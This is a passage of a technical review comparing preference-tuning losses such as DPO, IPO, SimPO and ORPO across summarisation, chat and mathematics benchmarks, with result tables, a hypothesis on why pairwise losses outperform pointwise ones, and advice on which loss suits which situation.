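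The table gives the best result for each loss. For summaries, it shows the win rate against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. For chat, it shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and for mathematics, the average accuracy on six test sets. The summary and chat models are Llama 3, and the mathematics models are Qwen 2.5.

| | Type | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
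|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
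| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Every preference loss improved greatly on the SFT model, and the pairwise losses differed little from each other. On the 8B chat model, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other, with standard errors of about 0.8. Using odds instead of log-ratios did not consistently help or hurt.

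DPO and IPO sum over tokens, while SimPO and ORPO average over them, and neither pair was consistently ahead. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model scored 21.5 and 20.9 with the two averaged losses and 19.0 and 19.1 with the two summed ones, but the confidence intervals overlap. The tables don't include answer lengths, so they don't show whether averaging made the answers shorter.

SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points here, compared with 3.8 points in Meng and colleagues' 2024 Llama-3-Base set-up, which used the same two datasets and nearly the same model. However, SimPO was tested with only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β on the 8B model here. The search for DPO's β may also explain part of the difference. The best values were 0.003 on the 8B model and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, and a search that went no lower than 0.01 would have missed both.

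ORPO's top score on the 8B model depends on finding the right setting. Its three best runs averaged 25.7, with a standard deviation of 2.3, while DPO's averaged 26.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Someone who can try only a few settings could therefore expect about the same result from DPO as from ORPO.

### Why pairwise losses may do better

The clearest difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. On the 8B chat model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, by 5.1 points on average. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B, but on the 3B chat model the difference was only 0.5 points. In mathematics, the separation was clear at 14B but not at 7B.

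The eight losses differ in more than whether they are pairwise or pointwise, so the best evidence comes from comparisons where only that changes. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, use the same odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on the 8B chat model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used AlphaPO's score in both types of loss. On mathematics with the 14B model, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%.

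They suggest that pointwise losses waste part of the model's capacity. Some prompts have high scores for all their responses and others have low ones. This doesn't affect a pairwise loss, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, but it does affect a pointwise loss. The table shows a pair that the model already ranks correctly, before and after both scores fall by 2. The pairwise loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l) and the pointwise one is −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

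| Chosen score, r_w | Rejected score, r_l | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

A model trained with the pointwise loss can more than halve its loss here without ranking anything better. According to the hypothesis, learning such shifts takes up capacity the model could have used for pairs it still ranks wrongly. This should matter most for tasks of medium difficulty, because on an easy task the model has capacity for both, and on a very hard one it has too little to remove the shifts.

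A small simulation fits this explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of numbers, with and without an artificial shift for half of the prompts. All losses were equally accurate without the shift. With it, the pairwise losses were more accurate for networks with three hidden units, but there was no clear difference with one unit or more than four.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The scores of the 8B chat models varied more between prompts under pairwise losses, as predicted, but the results for the 3B models were mixed. The researchers also had no independent measure of difficulty. They classed the 3B summaries as easy and the 3B chat task as hard after seeing that the losses performed alike on both, so the hypothesis needs a test on tasks whose difficulty is known in advance.

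### Why ORPO's rank changed

ORPO performed far worse than DPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison but matched it in Gorbatovski and colleagues'. The starting model does not explain the difference, because both groups started from fine-tuned models. Meng and colleagues chose these models because ORPO performed worse when it started from the base models.

Meng and colleagues kept the fine-tuning term in ORPO's loss, while Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped it and tuned β. They found that the term alone lowered ORPO's controlled win rate by about 11 points. A low rank for ORPO in a comparison may therefore be due more to the fine-tuning term than to the odds ratio.

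### RainbowPO's tests of single components

*RainbowPO* instead adds one component at a time to DPO. It trains Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs on pairs of the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model. It measures raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The table gives the average change in the four win rates, in points. In the second column, the baseline is DPO with length normalisation.

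| Added component | To DPO | To length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | |
| Mixed reference (described below) | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Weighting by the uncertainty of each pair | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling of the training answers | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Constant target margin | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.2 | |
| SFT term | | −2.3 |

Length normalisation was the only component that clearly helped on its own, raising the controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The raw win rate stayed at about 42% even though the answers became 10% shorter, as one would hope from a length correction. The gain in the controlled rate is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain.

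The margin result seems to conflict with SimPO, where a target margin helped. The paper explains this by treating γ as a substitute for the reference model, which is of no use when the real one is present. Its mixed reference combines the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

logit = β · (a_w − a_l) − α · β · (a_w,ref − a_l,ref) − (1 − α) · γ

Here a is the average log-probability of a response. The loss is LN-DPO at α = 1 and SimPO at α = 0. For the worked pair at β = 2 and γ = 1, the logit is +0.2 for LN-DPO, −0.6 for SimPO and −0.2 halfway between them. An intermediate α did better than either extreme, but α is another parameter to tune.

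The paper's direct comparison of DPO and SimPO shows how much the result depends on the number of epochs and the judge.

| | Controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | Controlled, Llama 3 70B | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 38.0 | 55.5 | 1,989 |
| SimPO, one epoch | 48.0 | 61.9 | 1,730 |
| DPO, three epochs | 43.7 | 60.1 | 2,284 |
| SimPO, three epochs | 48.4 | 60.9 | 1,843 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO's lead fell from 10 points after one epoch to under 5 after three. With Llama 3 70B, it almost disappeared. In both cases SimPO's answers were shorter. A developer who can train for only one epoch has more reason to prefer SimPO than one who can train for longer.

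### Other models and tasks

SimPO has less of an advantage in results outside chat benchmarks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares it with DPO by training Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on pairs written by two weak models. After a search over learning rates, dataset sizes and four combinations of β and γ, SimPO averaged 62.4 on eleven benchmarks, against 63.4 for DPO. Most of that gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. The averages on the other ten differ by only 0.3 points.

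Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics and found that the ranking of the losses changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was the worst preference loss, with 38.7% accuracy on GSM8K against 49.1% for DPO, and none of 19 alternative losses was significantly better than DPO. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

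These results are hard to apply because Li used β = 0.1 for the losses and γ = 0.5 for SimPO without tuning them for each method. For SimPO, these values set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability, which would make a typical chosen token about 150 times as probable as a rejected one. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against SimPO when properly tuned.

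Much of the difference at 7 billion parameters came from the format of the answers. SimPO was 9.4 points ahead of plain fine-tuning under strict scoring, but the two were within a point of each other when the scorer also accepted answers in other formats.

ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant under a strict test with five runs per loss and a correction for multiple comparisons. The lead may have little to do with the odds ratio, because ORPO includes a fine-tuning term, and plain fine-tuning also outperformed DPO at this size (54.4%).

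The choice of data can matter more than the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. Llama 3.1 8B, with fine-tuning and preference training on Reddit data only, won 38% of comparisons with human-written news summaries after DPO and 35% after ORPO. When a larger model supplied the preferred summaries for news articles, the win rates rose to 79% and 82%. Plain fine-tuning on those summaries reached 83%. The outputs also became much more uniform. The judge was a language model and may have favoured model-written text.

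Short answers are another special case because length normalisation has little to correct in them. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) used preference losses to classify interview transcripts by signs of anxiety and depression. ORPO's best macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the classes, was 0.32, compared with 0.25 for DPO. After rebalancing the classes in the training data, the scores were 0.38 and 0.35. Each configuration had only four runs. ORPO's fine-tuning term probably helps here because it directly trains the model to produce the correct label.

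The choice of checkpoint can also change a ranking. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment on teaching a model new facts, IPO reached 55.7% accuracy at its best checkpoint, close to DPO's 56.0%. By the end of training, IPO had fallen to 46.0%, while DPO was still at 54.6%. Yamamoto and Kawahara left out ORPO and SimPO, which use no reference model, because they wanted one to protect what the model already knew.

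### Which loss to use in which situation

For a developer with a good fine-tuned model and no special constraints, length-normalised DPO is a reasonable first choice. It keeps a reference model, and it produced shorter answers than DPO in both comparisons that measured length. The expected gain over well-tuned DPO is small, so it makes sense to spend most of the budget on tuning β and the learning rate and on the data.

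A shortage of memory is rarely a reason to drop the reference model. Its log-probabilities can be computed in advance, and when training with LoRA, switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the reference model. SimPO is a good option if even the extra pass over the data takes too much compute, or if there is time for only one epoch. The policy then needs regular checks for drift.

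When there is no separate fine-tuning stage, ORPO with its fine-tuning term is the obvious candidate, but it is worth testing against a short fine-tuning stage (10,000 to 20,000 dialogues may be enough) followed by DPO. DPO can also start directly from a base model. In Karouzos and colleagues' news test, DPO used this way won 58% of comparisons and ORPO won 48%.

When the two responses differ greatly in length, the right loss depends on why. LN-DPO or SamPO can stop the longer response from dominating the gradient. If raters preferred long answers for their length, R-DPO is more suitable because it corrects for this bias in the labels, provided α suits the length differences in the data. If the longer responses are better because they contain more, plain DPO may be the safest, combined with a check on the length of the trained model's answers.

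When the starting model is weak, it is better to use a loss with a reference model and a small β. DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, held up best in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs with very little fine-tuning data. The Mistral-Base runs showed that a weak model also benefits from being able to move further from its starting point, which suggests including β values below 0.01 in the search for DPO. More fine-tuning data may help more than either choice.

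If a program can check the answers, accuracy should decide between the losses, because it does not depend on a judge's preference about length. On the 14B mathematics models, DPO and ORPO scored about 1.3 points higher than SimPO, and SimPO needed a β of 20 to get that close. Reinforcement learning is also an option because the checker can supply the reward. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a method that samples several solutions and reinforces the better ones reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points more than DPO. That advantage disappeared on harder competition problems.
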